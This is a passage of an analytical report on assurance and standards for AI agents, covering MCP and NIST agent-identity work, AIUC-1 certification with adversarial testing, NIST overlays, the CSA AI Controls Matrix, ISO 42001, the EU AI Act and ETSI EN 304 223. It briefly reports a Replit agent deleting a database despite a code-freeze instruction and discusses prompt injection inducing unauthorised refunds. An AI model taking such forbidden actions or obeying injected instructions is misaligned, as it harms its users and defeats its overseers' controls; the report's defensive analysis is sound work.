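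MCP's developers acknowledge some of these gaps. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) listed agent identity among the priorities for coming releases. It says that the current design assumes a person with a browser can give consent, while the caller is increasingly an agent acting for someone who is absent. It also says that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The developers still have to finalise their DPoP specification, and they want an agent that starts another agent to be able to give it narrower permissions than its own.

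An optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the protocol's blog describes as stable, lets a company grant access to MCP servers centrally through its staff login system, so employees don't have to approve each connection themselves. This could make the inventory easier to keep, at least for connections made through that system.

### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) covers some of the same questions. This concept paper, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April, proposes a project to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth and MCP, to AI agents. It comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them.

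The project would cover how to tell agents from people, grant agents rights, link their actions to the users they act for, log activity, and track where an agent's data came from. One question for readers is how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will require. Our support agent has a mild form of this problem when a ticket mentions a second order, but the problem is much worse for a coding agent told to repair a failing program.

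The proposed scope leaves out some of the cases where companies most need help. Booth and colleagues focus on agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use, and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. A shop that connects our support company's agent presumably trusts the supplier, but it controls neither the agent nor where its token is stored. Booth and colleagues also exclude systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions, which seems to rule out Copilot as it worked in EchoLeak.

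The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November conference talk. NIST used the responses in *Back to the Future*, which warns against shared credentials, long-lived tokens and too many approval requests. In September, NIST (2026) separately finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

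*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, sets out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also call for human involvement in higher-stakes situations and an action log that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

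The NCCoE still plans demonstrations and a practice guide. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments, and the NCCoE invites feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires a supplier to follow NIST's principles.

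A reader commenting on *Back to the Future* raises a harder problem. An agent can switch tools, pass work to another agent or find a different route to its goal, so every identity and permission may be valid even though the agent is no longer doing what its user authorised. Transaction Tokens, one of the specifications NIST mentions, would carry the context of the original authorisation through the whole chain of calls. If the shop owner had authorised only a refund for order 4417, the payment service could then reject one for order 4418.

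## AIUC-1: a certificate that includes testing of the agent

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents. Its certificate covers many of the questions that a buyer of our support agent could otherwise ask the supplier separately about the agent's scopes, stored tokens and test results. The company behind AIUC-1 tests each agent by attacking it before issuing the certificate. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires this testing.

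### Who wrote AIUC-1 and what it covers

That company is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised 15 million dollars to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, from investors including Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC's first authorised auditor, AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) and the research organisation MITRE. A consortium of security executives also took part. Schellman put the consortium's membership at more than 60 in February 2026, and a later KPMG announcement put it at more than 250. These numbers show interest from large companies, but not how much say the members have over the text. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative of a single small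 company.

The requirements fall into six areas. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a summary by an AI evaluation company, lists 49 requirements in the January 2026 version: 7 on data and privacy, 9 on security, 12 on safety, 4 on reliability, 15 on accountability and 2 on harm to society. The safety requirements mostly concern harmful or off-topic answers, while the reliability requirements cover invented facts and unauthorised tool calls. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company with an AIUC-1 certificate, counts 51 requirements, so a buyer should ask which version the auditor used.

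According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the audit is annual, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between audits.

### From scoping to renewal

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) says that most organisations need about four to eight weeks to get through the assessment. For the support company, it would go roughly like this:

1. The company and its auditor define which agent they are assessing. Sensiba, another accredited firm, also reviews the system's architecture at this point. A company with several agents would typically start with the riskiest, which here is the one that pays refunds.
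2. AIUC's staff collect the company's policies, technical documents and test procedures, and look for gaps.
3. AIUC's staff help the company close the gaps, for instance by rewriting a policy or adding a technical safeguard.
4. AIUC attacks the agent and records how it behaves.
5. The auditor examines the evidence against the standard. Sensiba (2026) says that this includes production code, configuration and logs.
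6. AIUC issues the certificate. It then retests the agent each quarter, and the auditor returns after a year.

Inspecting the code and configuration is better than accepting a policy document, because an auditor who reads the code around the payment tool can see whether the software compares each refund with the order's price. The speed of the process is less reassuring. Schellman's own Terry O'Brien was among the accountants who complained about hurried SOC 2 work. Four weeks is long enough to send an agent thousands of attacks, but not to watch staff respond to alerts over many months. The auditor can compensate only by reviewing older logs.

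Several established firms now do the audits. Sensiba names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind, which certified Microsoft 365 Copilot under ISO 42001. BSI also advertises the service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

### The requirements on attacks, actions and suppliers

The table covers the requirements closest to the cases in earlier sections. The second column paraphrases LatticeFlow's summary of the January version. The third is an interpretation based on the kinds of evidence Schellman and Sensiba describe, so auditors may ask for something different.

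| Requirement | What the company must do | Evidence that could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Have qualified outsiders test the agent against adversarial inputs, using a recognised classification of attacks | The testers' report, listing the attacks and their results |
| B002 | Detect adversarial inputs in real time, raise an alert and respond | The detector's settings, past alerts and records of what staff did about them |
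| B006 | Restrict the agent's access and actions to its declared purpose | A list of its credentials and scopes, and a forbidden action that failed when someone tried it |
| D003 | Prevent tool calls that are unauthorised, reach restricted information or exceed their intended scope | The code that checks each call, and logs of refused calls |
| D004 | Have outsiders test the agent's tool calls at least every three months | Dated test reports for each quarter |
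| E006 | Check model providers' data handling, security and legal compliance | Contracts, the provider's SOC 2 report and a record of the review |
| E009 | Continuously monitor and audit outsiders' access to the AI system and its data | Access logs, alerts and review records |

B001 and D004 make the biggest difference. A supplier that rated prompt injection "unlikely" and tested nothing could not meet B001, because the requirement applies however the supplier rates the risk. But AIUC-1 is voluntary, so that supplier could choose not to apply for it.

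A detector can satisfy B002 and still miss serious attacks, as Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email. An auditor could learn more by sending the agent 20 injections without telling the staff, then counting how many set off an alert and measuring how long they took to respond.

B006 and D003 overlap, but they cover different mistakes. For the support agent, B006 would rule out a credential that can export the customer list, because the agent never needs to do that. D003 would apply to the refund tool, which the agent does need, and might require the software to refuse any refund above the order's price. In LatticeFlow's wording, D003 requires "technical controls" as well as safeguards, while B006 mentions only safeguards, so a lenient auditor might accept a line in the agent's instructions as enough for B006. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was such an instruction, and the agent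 still deleted the database.

For D004, testers try to make the agent act without authority, reach restricted information or make decisions outside its role. For example, they could pose as a customer and try to get a refund on someone else's order. But ordinary refund fraud doesn't require the agent to act outside its role, so the agent could pass every tool-call test and still be easy to defraud.

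The supplier requirements are weaker. E006 covers model providers, and the usual evidence for it resembles what an auditor already collects for SOC 2's CC9.2. LatticeFlow's summary of E006 doesn't mention software packages, pinned versions or signatures on model files. A company could have reviewed its model provider thoroughly and still installed the malicious LiteLLM release. E009 covers outsiders' access to the agent, but the Drift thieves used an AI product's tokens to get into its customers' systems. B008 covers encryption and access controls where the model runs, and an auditor could reasonably extend it to stored tokens.

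None of the 49 summaries in the January list mentions MCP or requires a separate identity for each agent. B006 and D003 are broad enough to cover what an agent does through an MCP server. B007 covers access rights to AI systems, but only for users and administrators. According to ElevenLabs, the detailed controls under each requirement depend on what the agent can do, so an agent with MCP connections may face additional controls. Later versions of AIUC-1 may also be more explicit. The support company should be able to tell a buyer which MCP servers the testing included, which identity the agent used at each, and whether that identity belonged to the agent alone.

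Some requirements outside the table also matter to shops. The company has to prevent one customer's data from reaching another customer and limit the agent to information relevant to its task. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* adds that safeguards against leaks of personal data must cover logs as well as answers.

### What a pass means

Schellman says that AIUC tests for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, invented facts and harmful answers, among other things. Fieldguide (2026), whose certified agents help accountants carry out audits, describes testing with thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

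Suppose our support agent resisted all 417 prompt injection tests in an evaluation. Even if those tests were a random sample of the attacks it will meet, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 0.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, someone sending the agent 20 malicious tickets a day would succeed about once a week. Passing all 417 tests is good evidence against a major weakness, but the shop still needs a cap on refunds.

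It is also unclear how well an agent has to do in the tests to be certified. Neither Schellman's account of the process nor LatticeFlow's summary of the requirements gives a pass mark. An agent that resisted every attack might have the same certificate as one that let 3 percent through and passed after a few repairs. The pass mark could reasonably be stricter for an agent that pays out money than for one that only answers questions about opening hours.

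Drawing scenarios from real incidents keeps the tests relevant, but it doesn't tell a buyer whether the testers run the same attacks against every agent or study each refusal and change the attack. This difference matters as much as the number of tests, because fixed attacks tend to make a defence look stronger than it is. To tell buyers far more than a total of several thousand tests would, the support company could ask AIUC for permission to share a short account of the method, including how many attempts the testers made at each goal and whether they knew how the agent's defences worked.

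The agent may also change after the test, for example if the model provider releases a new version a week after AIUC's visit and the support company adopts it. According to LatticeFlow's summary, C002 requires internal testing before deployment, and E004 requires a named person in charge and a record of the approval. Both cover only changes that need "formal review or approval", so a company could treat a new model version as routine. If the provider updates the model without notice, the company might not start a review. AIUC's next test might be nearly three months away, and a change at a random time in the quarter would wait about six and a half weeks for that test on average.

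A careful company would rerun its own attack tests whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change, and hold back the new version if it does worse. Buyers can ask for the most recent quarterly results, as Zeltser recommends, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. They should also ask what AIUC does when an agent fails a retest. If the supplier has months to fix the problem, its customers could rely on a certificate for an agent that no longer meets the standard.

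Zeltser also warns that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which product to submit, with which tools and data. The support company could certify a version that looks up orders and then sell shops the version that pays refunds. The buyer has to compare the agent, tools, model version and data flows in the audit report with those it will use.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

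In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. According to Bramwell, the partners call it the first "comprehensive, independent review" of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, also presents it as the first of its kind.

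Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because a shop deciding whether to connect our support agent to its payment service needs to know about both the agent and the company around it. A SOC 2 examination focuses on the company, including how it hires staff, manages accounts and handles incidents, while AIUC-1 focuses on the agent.

Only a CPA firm can sign the SOC 2 opinion. In an ordinary AIUC-1 certification, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an accredited auditor collects the evidence and writes the report. One firm could do both audits, since Schellman, BDO, Grant Thornton and Sensiba are all accounting firms. Sensiba says a company can save work by pursuing AIUC-1 and ISO 42001 together because some of their controls overlap. The same should be true of AIUC-1 and SOC 2, since the SOC 2 auditor already looks at access rights and changes.

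With two separate engagements, the buyer would receive a SOC 2 report, an AIUC-1 certificate and the certificate's audit report. A buyer offered the joint version should find out whether the CPA firm's opinion covers the attack results or only has them attached. If the opinion covers them, the firm has to satisfy itself that AIUC's tests were sound, which would be a valuable second check. If they are only attached, the firm vouches for the usual SOC 2 controls, and the buyer relies on AIUC alone for the rest.

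The joint offering doesn't add an attack test to SOC 2, whose criteria the AICPA is revising separately. A supplier can still get a SOC 2 report without AIUC.

### AIUC's several roles

The main objection to AIUC-1 concerns its governance. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC also decides which firms may act as auditors, whereas independent accreditation bodies oversee the firms that certify companies under ISO 42001.

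According to Schellman, AIUC helps a supplier repair its agent and then tests the repairs, which adds to the problem. AIUC's staff would have to be willing to fail work that their colleagues had recommended. Schellman says that it only assesses and gives no advice, which is a useful separation, but it doesn't run the attacks.

The supplier also picks the auditor. Auditors that compete for repeat business may be reluctant to question a client's evidence too closely, a problem AIUC-1 shares with SOC 2. AIUC does carry out some checks on auditors. Before granting Sensiba full accreditation, it observed the firm auditing Cresta, which sells an AI platform for customer service. Observing an audit tests whether the auditor can apply the standard, though AIUC has a commercial interest in having more firms to sell it.

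Endorsements from AIUC's partners deserve some caution for similar reasons. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, lets companies in its public registry display an AIUC-1 mark and says this will help buyers judge those companies' agents.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A supplier that pays for certification likewise wants to pass.

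### Does selling insurance make the tests stricter?

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly. If AIUC certifies and insures a weak agent, it loses money when the agent causes a loss. Rating agencies didn't have to pay when bonds they had rated highly failed, so the comparison with them is unfair to AIUC in this respect.

I find the reply reasonable but incomplete. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten suppliers with weak agents would each pay 50,000 euros for certification, and that each agent has a 5 percent chance a year of causing an insured loss of one million euros. Certifying all ten would bring in 500,000 euros and cost an average of 500,000 in claims, so AIUC would gain nothing by being lenient, leaving premiums aside. If only five bought insurance, expected claims would fall to 250,000 euros, and AIUC would profit from being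 lenient. The incentive to be strict therefore depends on how many certified companies AIUC insures and whether it bears the losses itself, since a company that sells policies can pass much of the risk to other insurers.

An insurer can also protect itself without making the agent safer, by charging a higher premium, limiting the payout or excluding certain kinds of loss. AIUC could correctly judge our support agent to be fairly risky, price the policy accordingly and still make a profit, while the shop would see only the certificate. A buyer might learn more from the policy, because a high premium or an exclusion for fraudulent refunds would show that AIUC considers the agent risky. Suppliers may not want to share these terms, but a large customer can ask for them.

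Many agents run on the same few models, so a single new attack could cause losses at dozens of certified companies in the same week. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), acknowledges concentration and correlated behaviour as AI risks. The possibility of such losses gives AIUC a strong reason to look for weaknesses that many agents share. But losses on that scale are rare and may not appear for years, and until they do, lenient tests would look as profitable as strict ones.

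There seem to be no published data on whether certified agents suffer fewer successful attacks than others, or on how many claims AIUC has paid. This is not surprising, since the standard dates only from 2025 and its first outside auditor started in February 2026. Even good data would take time to interpret. If 2 percent of agents had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, 100 certified agents would average one incident a year and 100 others would average two, a difference that chance could easily hide.

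AIUC could provide some evidence sooner, because it tests every certified agent each quarter. If it published the attack success rates without suppliers' names, outsiders could see whether agents improve after certification and how often a model update makes them worse.

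## AI-specific controls from NIST, the CSA and European law

AIUC-1 is one company's product. NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), several standards bodies and the European Union have also written security requirements for AI. These are all voluntary except the EU's AI Act, whose security rules probably don't cover our support agent.

### NIST's overlays for five uses of AI

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies must use and many companies adopt by choice. The controls address threats from hostile attacks to human error and natural disasters, and each organisation adapts them to its own needs. An overlay is a ready-made adaptation for one technology or setting. It contains controls selected from the catalogue and reworded where necessary, along with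 added guidance and values that the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the five uses of AI for which NIST is planning overlays:

- generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses loans
- a single AI agent
- several agents working together
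- the development of AI models

Our support company would need the overlays on generative AI and single agents. If it split its product into one agent that reads tickets and another that pays refunds, it would also need the overlay on multiple agents.

According to its annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, NIST (2026) starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, matches each attack to SP 800-53 controls, and adapts those controls to the particular use. It assumes that the organisation already has the "moderate" baseline, the controls NIST recommends for systems whose failure would do serious harm. A start-up without a general security programme would therefore have to build one before the overlay was much use. NIST asked readers whether this assumption was reasonable.

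### Least privilege in the January 2026 outline

The outline covers eleven example controls. The most relevant to agents is AC-6, Least Privilege. NIST kept the requirement unchanged but wrote new discussion, the explanatory text below a control. It extends least privilege to AI agents and other non-human identities throughout the life of a model. It suggests separate, unshared identities for the software that trains a model, the service that runs it and the programs that monitor it. Each service account should have access to only specific datasets, model files and computers.

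Suppose the support company runs three programs under one account: the agent, a nightly test of 300 sample tickets, and a monitor that looks for odd answers. The agent needs to pay refunds, so all three programs can. A thief who copied the credential from the test computer could take money. If each program had its own identity, only the agent's credential would work at the payment service. An auditor could check this in a few minutes by trying to pay a refund with the test program's credential.

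However, NIST only asks organisations to "consider" separate identities, so the company could decide that one account was simpler and still meet the control. The discussion text resembles SOC 2's points of focus in this respect.

None of the other ten examples changes a requirement either, though the one for RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, specifies when to scan, which the control leaves open. The organisation would scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or the software around it, and at intervals based on its risk assessment. A supplier following this would have to scan after a significant model update, but it would still decide which updates were significant.

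The outline also comes close to setting a pass mark for attack tests. Under SA-15(1), on quality metrics, a company can set benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack, and NIST doesn't expect anyone to deploy a model that misses them. The company could choose an easy benchmark, but the number would be on record and a buyer could ask for it.

The advice under SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands, is weaker. The outline recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. That may suit factory sensor readings, one of the outline's two examples. The other is screening job applications. If a language model reads the applications, an ordinary sentence could manipulate it, which is why David C of Britain's NCSC warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. The outline doesn't mention prompt injection. NIST may be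 planning to cover it in the generative AI overlay, but an employer that thought of its screening tool as predictive AI might never read that overlay.

### A timetable that has slipped

NIST originally aimed to publish the first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By January it had moved the first two volumes to the third fiscal quarter (April to June 2026). The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only an August 2025 concept paper and the January outline when NIST last updated it on 20 October. In that update, NIST renamed the project, formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, to comply with September's executive order on "super intelligence". NIST does not appear to have published a full draft by early December.

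Companies with agents may have the longest wait, because NIST plans to start with an overview, then cover predictive AI, generative AI, development and finally agents. It intended to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft published on 9 November, appears to be the next edition of the underlying taxonomy. The January outline links each example control to numbered attacks in the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to revise those links before it finishes the overlays.

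The outline is still useful as a checklist. It lists further controls under consideration, including penetration testing, component provenance and authenticity, process isolation and output filtering. A company that already uses SP 800-53 could look these up in the existing catalogue and apply them to its agent now.

### The CSA's AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes a complete set of controls, the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, contains 247 control objectives, up from 243, in 18 domains. A control objective states a result that a company should achieve. Many of the domains cover conventional subjects, such as logging and incident management, but the first version also included a Model Security domain with 13 controls, and the CSA has kept that domain.

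Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) treats the accompanying assessment, audit and mapping materials as just as important as the larger number of objectives. That seems right, because some objectives are too short to guide anyone. The full text of AIS-11, the objective on agents, is "Establish security boundaries for agents."

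The CSA publishes separate guidance for different kinds of company in the AI supply chain. A model provider develops, trains and distributes models. An application provider builds products on them, and the customer uses those products. The CSA also has categories for cloud providers and for companies that run the services connecting models to applications. In our example, the model's developer is the model provider, the support company is the application provider and each shop is a customer.

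A model provider has to tell its customers who is responsible for what. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the provider is responsible for developing, validating and delivering the model, while the customer, the company that builds on it, is responsible for integrating it securely, monitoring its use and responding to incidents. The CSA recommends that the provider list these responsibilities in a "Model Security Manifest", along with usage limits and the settings the customer needs for secure use.

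If a malicious email gets the support agent to pay a refund, the model provider and the support company may share responsibility. The model provider should have analysed the attacks its model is exposed to (MDS-06), hardened the model against them (MDS-07) and filtered adversarial inputs (AIS-09). The support company should have limited what the payment tool would accept. A written division of duties keeps each company from assuming the other has dealt with the problem. But the matrix is voluntary, and a small application provider can't make a large model developer write a manifest.

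The checks for model providers are more demanding than anything in SOC 2. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an auditor assessing AIS-09 should confirm that the provider regularly hires or assigns people to attack the model, records what they find and uses it to improve its input checks. The attacks should include other languages, images and manipulated tokens. But the objective is for the provider to handle inputs "according to organisational policies", so the provider decides how many successful attacks are acceptable.

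The guidelines for agents are less convincing. For AIS-11, the auditor of a model provider checks the model's refusals and output filters, which the CSA describes as the first line of enforcement for an agent's boundaries. A limit in software, such as a cap on refunds, would be much firmer, and the application provider has to supply it.

### Model signing, from objective to audit evidence

The control on model signing, MDS-09, is an example of how the matrix turns an objective into something an auditor can examine. The objective is to sign models cryptographically and to verify the signatures whenever a model changes hands or a program loads it from storage. The CSA lists six checks for an auditor of the model's publisher. The right-hand column below lists suggested evidence for each check, using the publisher of the input filter that our support company downloads as an example.

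| What the auditor checks | Evidence that could satisfy the check |
|---|---|
| The publisher has a documented signing process that uses standard algorithms | The written procedure and the signing program's settings |
| It protects its private keys, restricts access to them and replaces them | The list of people and programs that can use the key, and the dates of past replacements |
| It signs every version and checkpoint before release | All releases from the public download page, each compared with its signature |
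| It distributes public keys or certificates securely | The page or service where users find the expected identity |
| It documents algorithms, key strengths and certificate authorities | A technical description that matches a real signature |
| It verifies signatures before deploying or distributing a model | The release log, and a test in which the release process rejects an altered copy |

The third check is the strongest if the auditor takes the list of releases from the download page. A publisher supplying the list could leave out a model that somebody uploaded by hand without signing. With 40 releases on the page, the auditor could test them all with a short program instead of sampling.

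The objective calls for verification every time a program loads the model from storage, but the sixth check only requires the auditor to confirm verification before deployment or distribution. Suppose a server verifies the filter on the day of deployment and then reloads it from disk every night without verifying it again. If someone altered the file in the second week, the server would load the altered version, and the publisher's audit would have found nothing wrong. An auditor who also read the objective would ask about the nightly reload.

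Neighbouring controls would catch some of this. MDS-02 covers scanning model files at every handover, and MDS-08 covers comparing hashes, though the minimum is once a year unless the model changes hands. MDS-13 calls for secure file formats, which would favour safetensors over pickle. Its audit guidance looks unfinished. The edition for model providers describes the duties of companies that connect models to applications, apparently because someone pasted in the wrong text.

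The support company still has to check the signature itself. A buyer could ask the company which signing identity its servers require for the filter, and what they do if the signature is missing.

### How STAR for AI assesses a company

The CSA runs an assurance programme called STAR for AI, with a public registry of participants. At Level 1, a company fills in the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire about how it implements the matrix, without an outside auditor. The company can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated scoring service, and add a badge to its registry entry, according to the CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*.

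Level 2 adds third-party assurance. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it on 20 November 2025, with Microsoft and Zendesk as the first recipients. The initial version required an ISO 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score (Cloud Security Alliance, *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*). The CSA presented this as an interim answer while the industry learned more about AI risks and developed better ways to assess them. The programme now also accepts ISO 27001, the two ISO certificates together, or SOC 2, each with a scored questionnaire (Cloud Security Alliance, *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*).

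A buyer who sees a Level 2 entry should find out which parts a person examined. In the initial version, an accredited auditor assessed the management system, while software scored the company's answers about AI-specific controls. Software can flag an answer on model signing that is vague or contradicts another answer, but it can't determine from a questionnaire whether the company's server would load an altered file. The entry is much stronger evidence if the auditor also tested the matrix's controls, and the audit report should show which ones.

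### What ISO 42001 certifies

ISO 42001 is a standard for AI management systems that organisations can be certified against. Its Annex A contains 38 reference controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026). The organisation must also assess any potentially serious effects of its AI systems on people and society. A certificate normally lasts three years, with annual audits to check that the management system still works.

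The difference between managing a risk and withstanding an attack is clearest when something fails. Suppose the support company sets a target of stopping 99 percent of injected emails but stops only 90 percent in its own tests. Under a management-system standard, it should record the shortfall, find the cause and plan a correction. If it does this promptly, an auditor may be satisfied and the certificate can remain valid while one malicious email in ten still works. Microsoft held an ISO 42001 certificate for Copilot before it had finished repairing EchoLeak.

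The certificate still has some value, because a company with a working management system is more likely to test its agent and act on the results. But it can be issued without anyone attacking the product, whereas AIUC attacks the product before issuing an AIUC-1 certificate.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a binding law that assigns duties according to what an AI system is for. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

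A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a machine or a medical device (Annex I). It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement, migration, and access to essential services such as credit. Customer refunds aren't on the list, so our support agent is probably outside Article 15, regardless of how much money it pays out. If the company added a feature that decided which customers were creditworthy enough to pay by instalments, that feature would probably be covered. Dhiman cites scholars who criticise this approach because the category depends mainly on the system's purpose rather than on a measurement of how likely and serious the harm is.

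For high-risk systems, the article requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. It then names AI-specific attacks that the provider's technical measures must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, or model evasion, in which inputs cause the model to make a mistake
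- confidentiality attacks, which extract information such as training data
- flaws in the model

The provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve these attacks, and to control their effects. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but it fits the general duty on resilience and arguably the third item. The list covers part of the model supply chain. A poisoned base model would fall under model poisoning, while a compromised package like LiteLLM would fall only under the general duty. Article 15 doesn't mention agents' permissions either, but a provider could hardly claim that its system was resilient if one manipulated document let an outsider use all of the system's access.

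The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, even if another company trained the model. The support company would therefore be responsible for the resilience of its instalment feature without being able to inspect the model inside it. The Act partly addresses this by requiring component suppliers to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs, though many free and open-source components are exempt. Separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025, require developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing. Those tests cover the model but not the refund tool or credit check that another company connects to it.

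For most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the provider checks its own system and declares that it conforms. Some biometric systems need assessment by an independent body, and products under Annex I follow the procedures that already apply to them. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, so a false declaration is a serious risk even if nobody checked it beforehand.

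These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for those in Annex I. The EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026. Dhiman gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the new dates, a buyer can't rely on Article 15 to make a supplier secure its product, though a contract can require the same security earlier.

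### The missing harmonised standard and ETSI EN 304 223

Article 15 doesn't define an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Under EU product law, that detail usually comes from harmonised standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but then has to show that it is good enough.

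The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a cybersecurity standard for this purpose, prEN 18282. It was unfinished in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. A draft gives no presumption of conformity, so a company planning for December 2027 should check the Official Journal before relying on the standard.

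ETSI, a third European standards body, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It developed from a voluntary British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover the design, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement of a system, and it assigns duties to developers, organisations that operate AI systems and those responsible for the data. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the AI Act's harmonised standards, so a system that follows EN 304 223 isn't presumed to comply with Article 15.

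Its provisions still suit the support agent better than many others. An AI system connected to other systems should have only the permissions it needs to function, and the company should assess the risk of granting them. A company that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must be able to justify the decision in writing. Developers should publish hashes of the model components they distribute, so that users can verify the components.

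Many change records omit edits to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system behaves. The standard calls for a log of these changes, which would include a product manager's edit to the refund instructions. After a major update, the developer should test security again as though the model were new. ETSI requires security testing before release and recommends independent testers with relevant skills, but it doesn't specify how many attacks to try or what success rate is acceptable.

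### Comparing the five instruments

The last three columns of the table list the provisions closest to each risk. These matches are interpretations of short texts, and the NIST row describes an outline that may change considerably.

| Instrument | Legal force for a private company | Outside assessment | Adversarial inputs | Model supply chain | Agent permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | Voluntary | Not required | Attack benchmarks chosen by the company; penetration testing under consideration | Provenance and authenticity under consideration | Least privilege for non-human identities; agent volume still to come |
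| CSA matrix with STAR for AI | Voluntary | None at Level 1, third party at Level 2 | Input checks, attack analysis, hardening and regular attack exercises | Scanning, hashes, signatures and secure formats | A short objective on agent boundaries |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Self-assessment for most Annex III systems | Names adversarial examples and model evasion | Names poisoned data and pre-trained components | Not named |
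| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Not required; independent testers recommended | Security testing before release and after major updates | Hashes, and written reasons for using weakly documented models | Only the permissions the system needs |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Needed for a certificate | Depends on the company's risk assessment | General duties on suppliers | Depends on the company's risk assessment |

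The CSA's matrix is the most specific on models. It lists signing keys, public keys and release procedures for auditors to examine, whereas Article 15 names model poisoning but leaves the countermeasures to the provider. Lawmakers had some reason to be general, because a list of techniques from 2024 might already look dated and EU legislation is slow to amend. The CSA can revise its guidelines at any time, but companies can ignore them without penalty.

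Agent permissions get the least detailed coverage. ETSI's rule is the clearest of the five, but the support company still couldn't use it to decide whether to cap refunds at 60 euros or have a person approve them. NIST's separate work on agent identity could provide some of the missing guidance, as could its agent overlay if it goes further than the January example.

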